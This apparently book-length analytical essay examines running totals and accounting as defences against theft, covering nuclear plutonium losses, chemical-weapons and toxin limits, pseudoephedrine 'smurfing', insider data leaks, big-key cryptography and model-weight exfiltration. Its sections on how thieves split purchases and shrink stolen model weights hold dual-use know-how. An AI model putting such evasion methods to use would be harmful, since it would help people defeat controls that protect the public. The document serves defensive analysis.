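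The Thorp plant at Sellafield in England lost plutonium without anyone trying to hide it, which makes the case close to an experiment in detecting losses. A pipe leaked for about nine months, until spring 2005, and let out liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or more than 20 kg a month. The nuclear accounting staff noticed a problem before anyone watching the safety instruments did, but only after eight months. They found it by comparing the plutonium expected in the incoming spent fuel with the amount the plant measured on arrival. The liquid had escaped into the building, so the plant eventually recovered from the mistake. A thief taking plutonium at the same rate for eight months would have had enough for more than 20 weapons by the IAEA's measure.

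### Taking stock more often

A plant can reduce s by closing its accounts more often, which is called near-real-time accounting, because less material passes through in each period. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so it can't be done weekly. Staff instead estimate the material inside running equipment from instruments and samples.

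In the 8,000 kg plant, about 154 kg passes through each week. If 1% uncertainty still applies, s for one week is about 1.5 kg, and a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a loss of about 5 kg 95% of the time. But 52 such tests would produce two or three false alarms a year. To bring the chance of any false alarm in a year down to 5%, the plant has to raise the threshold, which raises the detectable loss to about 7.3 kg, still below a significant quantity. Miller likewise found that weekly accounts could detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg. The 1% is optimistic, because estimates of the material in running equipment add further errors.

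If the same 8 kg disappears evenly over a year, the loss is only 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of s, and each weekly test is almost as likely to miss it as if nothing had gone. Statisticians therefore add up the evidence from week to week. In a cumulative-sum test, or cusum, the plant keeps a running score:

C(this week) = C(last week) + ID/s − k, or zero if that is negative

The plant raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k each week makes chance fluctuations fade, while a loss large enough to outweigh k raises C week after week. The table compares this test with one that checks each week separately. Both are applied to the same weekly differences, with s at 1.5 kg, k at 0.5 and h at 5, and both give a false alarm about once in 18 years.

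| Loss per week | Average wait for an alarm, each week alone | Average wait, cusum | Average loss before the cusum alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 kg | 13 years | 8 years | 62 kg |
| 0.75 kg | 4 years | 38 weeks | 29 kg |
| 1.5 kg | 1 year | 10 weeks | 16 kg |
| 7.5 kg | 1 week | just under 2 weeks | 13 kg |

The cusum detects medium-sized steady losses much faster than the other test, but sudden losses a little more slowly. For the smallest loss in the table, neither test comes close to raising an alarm before the thief has 8 kg. A plant can lower k to make the cusum more sensitive to tiny losses, but it must then raise h to avoid extra false alarms, which delays the detection of large losses.

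These figures assume that each week's errors are independent, but in real data they are related in two ways. First, this week's closing inventory is next week's opening inventory, so an error in measuring it pushes two successive differences in opposite directions. Analysts can correct for that mathematically. Second, a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every week, which is harder to correct for. A constant 1% bias would look just like 1.5 kg going missing each week, and staff who learn to dismiss it may also dismiss a real theft of that size.

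In 2001, Thorp's operator and its European inspectors declared the plant's near-real-time accounting "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accounts were not designed to track material in anything like real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. The leak may be a slightly unfair test, since the broken pipe fed the tank where the plant first measured the plutonium, so the escaped liquid would never have entered the weekly accounts. Even so, the plant had a serious gap if it could lose 190 kg outside its accounts.

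### Why it is hard to beat the yearly total

In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech showed that, if a thief can choose how to spread a loss over the year, drawing up 52 sets of accounts instead of one does not improve the plant's guaranteed probability of detecting the theft by the end of the year. The best guarantee comes from adding up all the inventory differences and testing the total.

The argument is easiest to follow when every week has the same s and independent errors. If a plant knew the pattern of losses in advance, its best test would weight each week in proportion to the amount lost that week. For an even loss, the weights are equal, so the best test is the sum. The sum's chance of raising an alarm depends only on the total loss, however it is spread over the weeks. No other test can guarantee a better chance of detection across all patterns with that total, because none can beat the sum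 when the loss is even. Avenhaus and Jaech's result also covers correlated errors, where the hardest pattern to detect may be uneven, and plants that divide their accounts by area instead of by week.

When the plant adds up the weekly differences, every intermediate inventory cancels out, because it is the closing figure for one week and the opening figure for the next. The total depends only on the year's opening inventory, receipts, shipments and closing inventory, just as if nobody had taken stock in between. With a yearly uncertainty of 1%, the detectable loss is still 263 kg.

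Testing the yearly total delays detection. If someone takes 8 kg in February, the plant doesn't test for the loss until December, and even then the chance of an alarm is 6%. The weekly test would have detected the same theft almost at once. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely, so analysts have to compare procedures on particular patterns of loss. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares a yearly test of the total with more frequent tests, including cusums, and argues that tests that give a result as the data arrive are the right kind for near-real-time accounting.

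A plant can run both the yearly and weekly tests if it divides its 5% false-alarm rate between them. An even split raises the smallest loss that the yearly test can detect from 263 kg to about 288 kg. That seems a small drop in sensitivity in exchange for catching an abrupt theft within a week.

### Detecting the removal instead of the shortage

The objection that accounting cannot detect small thefts is correct for a large plutonium plant. Lyman concludes that if plants cannot guarantee that they will detect any diversion, people should question whether they can safely handle plutonium in bulk. The usual reply is that plants also rely on containment (vaults, sealed containers and a limited number of exits), surveillance, and searches or radiation monitors at the doors.

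These measures address the statistical problem well because they do not get weaker as the plant gets bigger. A monitor that can detect 50 g of uranium on someone leaving a small laboratory can also detect it on someone leaving a huge factory. Luch had no such monitors, and nobody searched Smirnov's bag. If guards had had even an independent 10% chance of catching him each time, his chance of completing 25 to 30 removals without being caught would have been only 4% to 7%.

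Shielding can block radiation, so the IAEA recommends placing metal detectors beside the radiation detectors. It also recommends random searches, as well as measurements and document checks when an authorised shipment leaves, in case someone adds to the load. The plant should test how well its staff and equipment perform so that evaluators can use a measured chance of detection instead of a guess. Someone also needs to review the signals together, because an unscheduled vault visit, a broken seal and a small inventory difference may each seem harmless alone.

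The reply is weaker when the thief is the plant's operator or its government, because the guards at the gate then work for the thief. International inspectors have to rely on their own seals, cameras and measurements. According to Lyman, the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho named "open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in its success. Inspectors could not expect that cooperation from a government diverting plutonium.

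Accounting remains a useful check on everything else because it can reveal a loss by a route that nobody thought to watch, as it did at Thorp. The rule on minimum withdrawals also makes accounting more accurate, because staff can count sealed containers without measuring their contents again. As long as the seals are intact, these containers add almost nothing to s. Suppose a plant holds 100 kg and can measure loose material to within 1%. If all of it is loose, s is 1 kg and the detectable loss is 3.3 kg. If 90 kg stays sealed in the vault and only 10 kg is out for processing, the detectable loss falls to about 330 g. Reprocessing plants benefit less because much of their plutonium is in liquid moving through pipes, which staff can't seal in containers until the end of the process.

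## Running totals for toxins, chemical agents and drug precursors

Toxins, chemical agents and cold medicines pass through many laboratories and shops, so a buyer can split a large purchase among sellers who don't share records. The obvious defence is to limit each buyer's running total. But someone has to keep that total, and no single seller sees every purchase. This makes the task harder than counting material at a nuclear plant, which holds all of it on one site.

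### Limits on chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member countries, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Countries may keep small amounts of these for research, medicine, drug-making and protection against chemical weapons. Part VI of the treaty's verification annex sets the limits, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site provides the text under the title *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

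A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. It may also acquire no more than 1 tonne in any year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or withdrawing them from old weapons stocks. The yearly limit prevents a country from making a tonne, using it and making another several times a year, while the limit on holdings prevents it from saving up 10 tonnes over ten years.

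The treaty also limits production by type of site:

| Site | Yearly limit | Declarations and inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| The country's single small-scale facility | 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility, for protective purposes | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or drug-making | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories for the same purposes that make less than 100 g | Under 100 g each | No |

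At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500 litres. The production line must not be set up to run continuously. These rules limit how fast the facility can produce chemicals, and inspectors can probably check the size of a vessel more easily than a year's output.

The exemption for small laboratories applies to each laboratory separately. Twenty laboratories that each made 90 g a year would produce 1.8 kg in total, and none would have to declare it. The national ceiling still covers that production, but the government would have to find out the total for itself.

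The treaty's drafters presumably set the one-tonne ceiling with armies in mind. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons totalling about 72,000 tonnes, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty. One tonne is tiny by comparison but still much more than a terrorist would need, so the ceiling does little to protect against theft.

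A country may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another OPCW member, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer. After the year ends, each must also declare the quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer.

Because both the sending and receiving countries report transfers, the OPCW can compare their declarations. For 2023, 17 countries declared 29 Schedule 1 transfers. Both sender and receiver reported 28 of them, and only the receiver reported the other.

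The accounts match much less often for Schedules 2 and 3, which cover chemicals with more industrial uses. Of 807 transfers large enough to require a declaration, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567, or 70%. Many are probably clerical errors, but a real diversion could look the same at first, just as a theft from a plutonium plant can look like measurement error.

### The exception for saxitoxin

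The 30-day notice caused problems for laboratories that test shellfish. Saxitoxin is a Schedule 1 chemical that some marine algae produce. Shellfish accumulate it when the algae multiply in "red tides", and people who eat the shellfish can die. The laboratories need small amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate their tests.

In September 1998 the OPCW invited scientists and officials to discuss the problem. *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (OPCW, 1998) records that laboratories used to receive supplies within days, but under the treaty's rules they could wait up to six or eight weeks. Nobody could predict a red tide accurately, so a laboratory might run out just when it needed to test more shellfish. One supplier shipped saxitoxin in units of only 360 micrograms, and the amounts needed for testing were far below a lethal dose. Thirteen participants signed a statement that the notice period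 put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 mg could meet urgent research and health needs.

The treaty now contains an exception close to what the scientists wanted. Countries may give notice of medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 mg of saxitoxin or less as late as the time of transfer. The exception does not mention research, which the scientists had also asked it to cover.

The exception removes only the 30-day wait, so countries must still notify the OPCW of each transfer and include it in their annual declarations, with the quantity, recipient and purpose. If someone split a large order into many 5 mg parcels, the OPCW would lose its advance warning but could still add up the parcels from the declarations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires three days' notice of these small imports, compared with 45 days for other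 Schedule 1 chemicals.

### Exempt amounts of toxins in the United States

A laboratory in the United States normally has to register with the federal government before it can hold a listed toxin. The current text of eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins* exempts a holder from most requirements if the total it holds never exceeds the limit for that toxin. The limit is 1 mg for botulinum neurotoxins, 500 mg for saxitoxin, 1,000 mg for ricin and 10,000 mg for T-2 toxin.

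The limit applies to everything under the control of one principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project), one treating doctor or vet, or one commercial manufacturer or distributor. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that toxin given to someone the investigator supervises remains under the investigator's control, so it still counts towards the limit.

However, the exemption limits only how much someone holds at one time, not the total over a year. The Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the rules, was concerned that someone might stockpile toxins through "multiple orders below the excluded amount". It therefore made suppliers responsible for checking their customers, even when the amount is exempt.

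Before sending a toxin, the supplier must use "due diligence" and record the recipient's name, institution and contact details, the amount, and the legitimate need the recipient claims. The supplier must also report suspicious activity to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The health secretary can demand to see the supplier's records without warning.

The supplier has to use some judgement in deciding how suspicious to be. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* gives the example of a recipient who asks for a second exempt shipment after a week, saying that the first has run out. Under the guidance, the supplier should refuse and report the request if it becomes aware of suspicious activity. Otherwise, whether it can send the toxin depends on whether it believes that the recipient needs more so soon.

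A knowledgeable supplier may notice that a request makes no scientific sense, which a cap on quantity would not reveal. But the supplier earns money from the sale and sees only its own orders. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Interpretation*, a registered laboratory doesn't need the usual approved transfer form to receive an exempt amount. The details therefore stay in the supplier's files unless officials ask for them, and the rule doesn't require anyone to combine different suppliers' files.

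### Cold medicine and the shared sales record

American pharmacies provide the best evidence of what running totals achieve. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines, is also the main ingredient that small illegal labs in the United States use to make methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits each customer to 3.6 g a day and 9 g a month, however many purchases they make. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the customer's identity and log every sale.

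GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examines how well this worked. Where shops kept separate logs, a shop could not tell how much a customer had bought elsewhere, and police had to visit each shop to find out. Electronic tracking combined the logs. By December 2012, 19 states had systems that checked a customer's total during the sale and alerted the shop to refuse if it would exceed the limit. Seventeen used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the medicine's manufacturers fund. It adds up purchases across all the states that use it.

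In 2011, NPLEx blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states, about 2.7% of all attempts. It is hard to say how much methamphetamine that prevented. Some customers had probably lost count of how much they had bought, and the system also blocks people who are too young or have been convicted of making the drug. A determined buyer could also send a friend to buy the medicine.

GAO mainly judged success by the number of lab incidents, which are police seizures of labs, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. Nationally, incidents fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007, as first the states and then Congress restricted sales. Officials mostly credited the restrictions. By 2010, however, incidents had more than doubled from their low.

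| State | Approach | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 622 | 616 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 914 | 329 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 2,369 | 1,751 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 632 | 232 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington | No prescription rule | 962 | 547 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
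| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 561 | 359 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama | No prescription rule | 803 | 529 | 249 | 719 | 293 |
| All states | | 24,155 | 17,866 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

The 2011 figures are probably too low. Police only have to report an incident when they use federal money to clean it up, and that money was unavailable from February to September.

Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee had used electronic tracking the longest. Between 2007 and 2010, their combined incidents more than quadrupled, from 1,027 to 4,392, while incidents in the rest of the country rose by 84%. Tracking probably did not cause the difference, since states with a worsening problem had more reason to adopt it, and incidents might have risen faster without it. Still, the figures make a large benefit seem unlikely.

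### How buyers got round the limit

One of the two main reasons GAO gives for the rise is a new production method that let users make small batches with less pseudoephedrine, so each batch required fewer purchases. Because these batches were small, the number of incidents is a poor guide to the amount of drug produced. By an official estimate, Mexican trafficking organisations made roughly 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used, so closing every small lab would have done more to prevent fires and contaminated homes than to reduce supply.

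The other reason is splitting, which American police call "smurfing". Members of a group each buy up to the legal limit, often at several shops, and pool the medicine. In 2012, a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 g in nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases, of 2.4 g.

Eight people could have bought almost as much, 648 g, by using their own names and taking the full 9 g every month, so the false IDs probably helped mainly by making the group harder to notice. Each name accounted for less than 10 g on average, or about one month's allowance. Police checking the records would have seen dozens of people stocking up once, instead of eight people buying the maximum every month.

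Better identity checks would stop only some of this. Organisers also recruit real people, including students, pensioners and homeless people, and can afford to pay them because a box that costs $7 or less can resell for $30 to $100. Each recruit has a genuine ID and stays within the limit, so the system allows the sale.

The cap forces the group to make many purchases, but each has almost no chance of exposing the group because it looks like a purchase by someone with a cold. NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 2011. To find a group, somebody has to notice a link between its members, such as a shared address or repeated visits to the same shops on the same day.

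Refusing sales can also make investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee previously had systems that recorded purchases over the limit, so police could identify the buyers and use the offence to get a search warrant. When the states switched to NPLEx, buyers could no longer exceed the limit under one name, and officers told GAO that investigations took longer. A refusal also shows the buyer that the limit has been reached.

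NPLEx still gives police some leads. They can look up blocked purchases and ask for an alert when a particular person buys pseudoephedrine. A Tennessee task force did this with a known suspect and found that the suspect had sold the pseudoephedrine to someone making methamphetamine in Mississippi.

### Requiring a prescription instead

Oregon, Mississippi and 63 cities and counties in Missouri chose to require a prescription. Their rules set no maximum quantity and rely on a doctor or other prescriber to decide whether the patient needs the medicine, much as the toxin rules rely on the supplier. Oregon and Mississippi also enter each prescription in a state database, where prescribers and pharmacists can see how much a patient has already had.

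Incidents fell after both states introduced the requirement, and GAO concluded that the requirement appeared to have contributed. For Oregon, GAO compared the rate of lab seizures per 100,000 people with the rate in other states, before and after the requirement. It adjusted for differences such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. As a check, it built a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted mix of other states that closely resembled Oregon before the requirement. GAO did not have enough data to do this for Mississippi.

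The raw counts are less persuasive. Oregon's incidents fell by 91% between 2005 and 2010, but Washington's fell by 92% without a prescription rule. Mississippi's fell by 66% between 2010 and 2011, but the cleanup money ran out that year. Incidents fell by a combined 62% in neighbouring Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, which had no statewide prescription rule. Tennessee's rose by 8%, so the lack of money did not affect every state equally.

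In Missouri, incidents fell in the communities that required a prescription, while the state total rose by nearly 7% between 2010 and 2011. This is harder to explain by differences between states, although some buyers may have gone to the next county. GAO also found that people in the prescription-only states were getting some pseudoephedrine from elsewhere. A national rule would close that route, so it might work better than the state rules did.

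Overall, the evidence suggests that requiring prescriptions reduces the number of small labs more than tracking does, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Prescriptions also burden people with colds. *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013), in the trade publication Pink Sheet, cites a study estimating that a prescription requirement would cut use of these medicines by 83% and lead roughly 60 million people not to seek treatment. The manufacturers' association, which backed the study, also funds NPLEx and so had an interest in the result. GAO found too little data to judge the overall effect on consumers. Limited information from health workers in Oregon and Mississippi suggested that their workload had not increased substantially.

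### Shared records, sound identities and a law against splitting

A running total works only if sellers share one record and can tell who is buying. Schedule 1 transfers nearly meet both conditions, because there are only about thirty a year and governments report them under their own names. Toxin suppliers may know their customers well, but they have no shared record. Pharmacies that use NPLEx do share one, but buyers can evade it by using false IDs or recruiting other people to buy for them. A customer of an online AI service can similarly evade a limit by opening many accounts. Even when identities are reliable, a total can cover too little. The American limit on nuclear loads in transit, for example, applies to each company separately.

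Lawmakers can also punish the splitting itself. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add together those they know are for the same person on the same day. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime, called structuring, to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, even if the depositor earned the money honestly.

The law against splitting deposits is easier to justify than a limit on pseudoephedrine purchases because the bank reports a large deposit but still accepts it. A customer with honest money therefore has little reason to split it, and a series of deposits just under $10,000 is itself suspicious. The pseudoephedrine limit blocks the purchase, so a family in which everyone has a cold may have a good reason to send two people to the pharmacy. Prosecutors in a structuring case must still prove that the person meant to avoid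 the report, so a shopkeeper who takes in about $9,000 a week and deposits it every Friday has done nothing wrong.

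## What changes when the protected thing is data

A stolen box of cold medicine is missing from the pharmacy's stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and nothing in the data store shows that a second copy exists. Most of the defences in the previous sections are therefore weaker for data, although data also has two properties that help the defender.

### How copying differs from taking

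Taking stock cannot reveal that data was copied, because copying does not change the inventory difference. The defender can still catch a thief opening the file or sending it out, but cannot later notice that something is missing. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied a very large number of its documents in 2013. That December, US officials told the New York Times that they might never know everything he had taken.

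The owner also can't be sure of getting back every copy of stolen data. Police who found the uranium Smirnov stole could weigh it and lock it up again, but someone who hands back a stolen disk may have kept a copy and can easily make more. A plant can therefore subtract returned material from the amount a suspect holds, while a data owner can't reduce the total when a disk is returned.

The target quantity is also harder to define. A few grams of plutonium can't make a nuclear explosive, but a tenth of a bank's customer list exposes a tenth of the customers to fraud, so a cap on copying the list reduces the damage roughly in proportion. A single page of a design document may hold the part that matters, in which case a cap on quantity does very little. Caps work best on a large file that is useless until the thief has nearly all of it.

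Computers can count data exactly, whereas a plutonium plant that handled 8,000 kg a year could not reliably detect a loss smaller than about 263 kg. A network meter can count 8,000 terabytes of outgoing traffic to the last byte. But the defender still has to work out how much of that traffic was legitimate, and could mistake the theft of two terabytes for a small increase in normal use.

Some data also lose value with time. A stolen password is worthless once its owner changes it, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. If a thief can copy only 5 GB a day, a 2-terabyte file takes 400 days to steal. If the owner replaces the file with something much better every year, the thief ends up with an old version even if nobody notices the theft. That helps a company worried about its competitors, but it helps less if the danger is what the file lets someone do. An AI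 model that could help to build a weapon could still do so after a better model came out.

### Secrets too large to steal quickly

Cryptographers have worked out what a cap on leaked data can guarantee in an ideal case. An ordinary encryption key is 128 or 256 random bits, short enough for malicious software to send out in a single message. In the bounded-retrieval model, the key is so long that nobody could extract all of it unnoticed. The thief may take up to L bits of any information about the key, including a summary calculated from the whole of it.

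Suppose the key has K random bits. Before any leak, the thief's chance of guessing it is 2^−K. After L bits have leaked, the chance is at most

2^−(K − L)

To see why, let P be the probability of guessing the key with the help of the leak. A thief without the leak could make up L bits at random and use them as if they were real. The made-up bits would be right with probability 2^−L, so this thief would guess the key with probability at least P × 2^−L. But nobody can guess K random bits with probability greater than 2^−K, so P can't exceed 2^−(K − L). In this sense, about K − L bits of uncertainty remain. If 100 GB leaks from a key of 1,000 GB, the thief still has 900 GB to guess.

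This protects the key as a whole, but the thief may still know the first 100 GB perfectly, which would break any encryption system that always used that part. In *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016) therefore designed a system that chooses random positions throughout the big key for each message and makes an ordinary short key from the bits there. To read the message, the thief must predict the bits at all of those positions.

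How well a thief can do this depends on what leaked. Suppose the leak can be a third as long as the key. The simplest plan is to copy a third of the key and guess the rest, which gets any one bit right with probability

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The thief can do better than copying a third of the key by dividing it into groups of three bits and recording whether most of the bits in each group are 0 or 1. This summary is the same size as the partial copy, and any one bit matches the majority of its group three times out of four. If the computer uses 20 positions, each in a different group, the thief predicts them all about once in 315 attempts with the summary, compared with once in 3,300 with the partial copy.

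Even better summaries exist. Bellare and colleagues' main result is a proven upper limit on the thief's chance of success, whatever the leak contains. A designer can use this limit to work out how many positions are enough. Against the majority method, about 310 positions would make the thief's chance as small as that of guessing a 128-bit key.

The main burden of a big key is storage, since the computer reads only a small part of the key for each message. Bellare and Dai (2017) identified the number of reads from slow storage as the main remaining burden, and reduced it by reading the key in blocks. The user must also replace the key eventually, because L covers everything that leaks during the key's lifetime. A thief who takes 100 GB a year has the whole 1,000 GB after ten years.

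#### What carries over to model weights

If only L bits leave a data centre, a thief outside can't receive more than L bits of information about a model's weights, however cleverly an accomplice inside compresses or disguises them. The same limit applies to any other data. L must include everything that leaves by any route, though, because a strict limit on the network connection doesn't help if someone can walk out with a disk.

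The figure of K − L does not carry over, because weights are not random. Nobody can reliably compress random bits, but weights contain patterns, some of which the thief may already know. Suppose a company changes 1% of the weights in a published model that has a trillion of them. A thief who downloads the published model then needs to steal only the changes. At two bytes per weight, these take about 30 GB, including 10 GB to record which weights changed, compared with 2,000 GB for the full file.

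A thief may also be satisfied with an imperfect copy. An encryption key is useless if even one of the bits the computer uses is wrong, but a model can still work with small errors in its weights, so a reduced-size copy may serve almost as well. For a defender, K is therefore the size of the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. Defenders have to find that number through experiments on the model, because cryptographic theory can't supply it. The number may fall as compression methods improve.

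### Insiders who copy files

Most experience with data theft by insiders concerns documents, which take up far less space than weights. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from classified military networks. About 250,000 of them were diplomatic cables, which took up roughly 1.6 GB as text. That fits on three CDs, so a limit of one disc per day would have delayed their theft by two days.

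The US military instead restricted who could copy anything onto removable media, such as discs and memory sticks. In March 2011, Pentagon officials told a Senate committee that they had disabled such copying on all but about 12% of the computers on the military's secret network. Those computers kept it for operational reasons, with controls such as designated machines that two people had to operate together. Like the two-person rule at a nuclear vault, these restrictions apply however little someone takes. Their value depends on how closely people supervise the computers that can still copy.

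System administrators are a harder problem because they may be able to change the settings that enforce a restriction. After the leaks by Snowden, who was a system administrator, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators too. Removable media matter even more for model weights, since a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes and filling a fast one takes a few hours.

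#### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on the systems that run AI models in Google's data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, but the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* raised the number to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them.

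That is about three files a day on average. The trial evidence showed that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. If each page took up 100 KB, the total was about 200 MB, or 0.6 MB a day. An hour-long video call can use several times as much data as the whole theft. No employer could set a limit on outgoing data low enough to stop this and still let its engineers work. A limit is more promising for a set of model weights that fills two terabytes, which is 10,000 times as large.

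A count of confidential files sent to private accounts would have been more useful than a count of bytes. Google had much of the information it needed, since it logged employees' file transfers and monitored certain kinds of outgoing data, but it did not immediately detect the uploads.

Google did detect a further upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, but he did not mention the earlier files. Google found those only around 29 December, when it searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself at a Beijing conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. That was 19 months after the first upload, and Ding by then had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January and later found the files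 in his account.

Google evidently hadn't searched far enough back when it first caught him. Detecting one removal is a reason to look for earlier ones. Good logs make this easier for data than for plutonium, because investigators can add up last year's transfers even if nobody measured them at the time. The signed statement also shows that an owner gains little from a promise to delete files, since even the FBI, after finding the files, could not prove that there were no others.

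A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The theft convictions remained, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

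### Limits on selling personal data

The United States also uses running totals for data that companies trade legally. Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations restricts deals that could give the governments of six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to Americans' sensitive data. Most of the restrictions took effect in April 2025 and apply only to "bulk" data. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), defines "bulk" by the number of Americans or devices covered in the preceding 12 months.

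| Type of data | Bulk threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as on a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health | More than 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | More than 10,000 people |
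| Certain combinations of identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

Above the threshold, an American company may not sell the data to a buyer in a country of concern, or to certain people and companies linked to one. It may still hire them as staff or suppliers, or accept their investment, if it follows government security requirements, although the rule is stricter for genomes and similar data. In an example from the law firm Jackson Lewis, an American company hires a data processor half-owned by someone who lives mainly in China. The restrictions apply to any amount of data related to the US government, such as the location of devices at sensitive sites.

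The rule counts people because bytes would be a poor measure of the harm. The raw data for one genome can fill 100 GB, while a fingerprint record may need less than a kilobyte. A limit of 1 GB would block a single genome but allow the fingerprints of a million people. The thresholds are judgements about how many people's data would pose an unacceptable risk, whereas the threshold for plutonium is based on the amount needed for an explosion. Anonymous and encrypted data count too, which is sensible because nobody can take the data back, and the buyer might later find a way to identify the people or break the encryption.

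Because the rule totals deals over 12 months, a company can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting a sale. If it sells 600 people's fingerprints to a Chinese buyer in March and another 600 people's in October, it has sold bulk data. But the total covers only deals between the same American party and the same foreign party. Ten American companies could each sell 900 people's fingerprints to one buyer, who would then have 9,000 people's, and no seller would have reached the threshold. Organising this deliberately would be illegal, because the rule separately prohibits deals meant to evade it, much as the law on structuring does for bank deposits. Sellers who didn't know about each other would have done nothing wrong, and they have no shared record like the pharmacies' to warn them.

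A yearly window also suits some data better than others. It makes sense for pseudoephedrine because a customer who bought a box last winter has probably used it, but a buyer of genomes still has them. Someone who bought 100 people's genomes from the same company each year would have 1,000 after ten years, all about as informative as when they were bought. Location data go out of date faster, although an old record can still reveal where someone lives. A lifetime total would be safer for data that keep their value, but companies would have to keep records for much longer.

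### Cryptocurrency and the value of a pause

Cryptocurrency is data, but its owner no longer has it after a theft, as with a physical object. Each coin's movements appear in a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so the defender, like anyone else, can see that coins are gone and exactly how many. But a transfer can take seconds, and usually nobody can reverse it, so a limit on withdrawals mainly gives the operators time to stop the next withdrawal.

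Thieves and friendly hackers have both broken into the Ronin bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Such a bridge holds the coins that customers deposit on one blockchain while they use equivalent coins on another, so its holdings can grow very large. In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million from Ronin in two withdrawals. The operators did not notice for six days, although the ledger was public.

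In August 2024, an upgrade caused the bridge to misread how many of its operators had to approve a withdrawal, as CoinDesk's *Ronin Bridge Paused, Restarted After $12M Drained in Whitehat Hack* (2024) reports. This time the bridge had a cap on each withdrawal. According to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024), the hackers took 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, a coin worth about a dollar. Those were the maximum amounts for a single transaction and came to about $12 million, while the bridge held more than $850 million. The hackers were "white hats", who look for weaknesses to report them, and HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, says the money was returned.

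Ronin's operators credited the cap with preventing further damage. They were probably right about that day, but a malicious thief might not have stopped. Moving $850 million would have taken about 70 withdrawals of $12 million. Ethereum, the blockchain involved, adds a new batch of transactions every 12 seconds, so at one withdrawal per batch the thief would have needed about 14 minutes. The operators paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first suspicious transaction, so the cap would have been too weak unless something else slowed the thief down.

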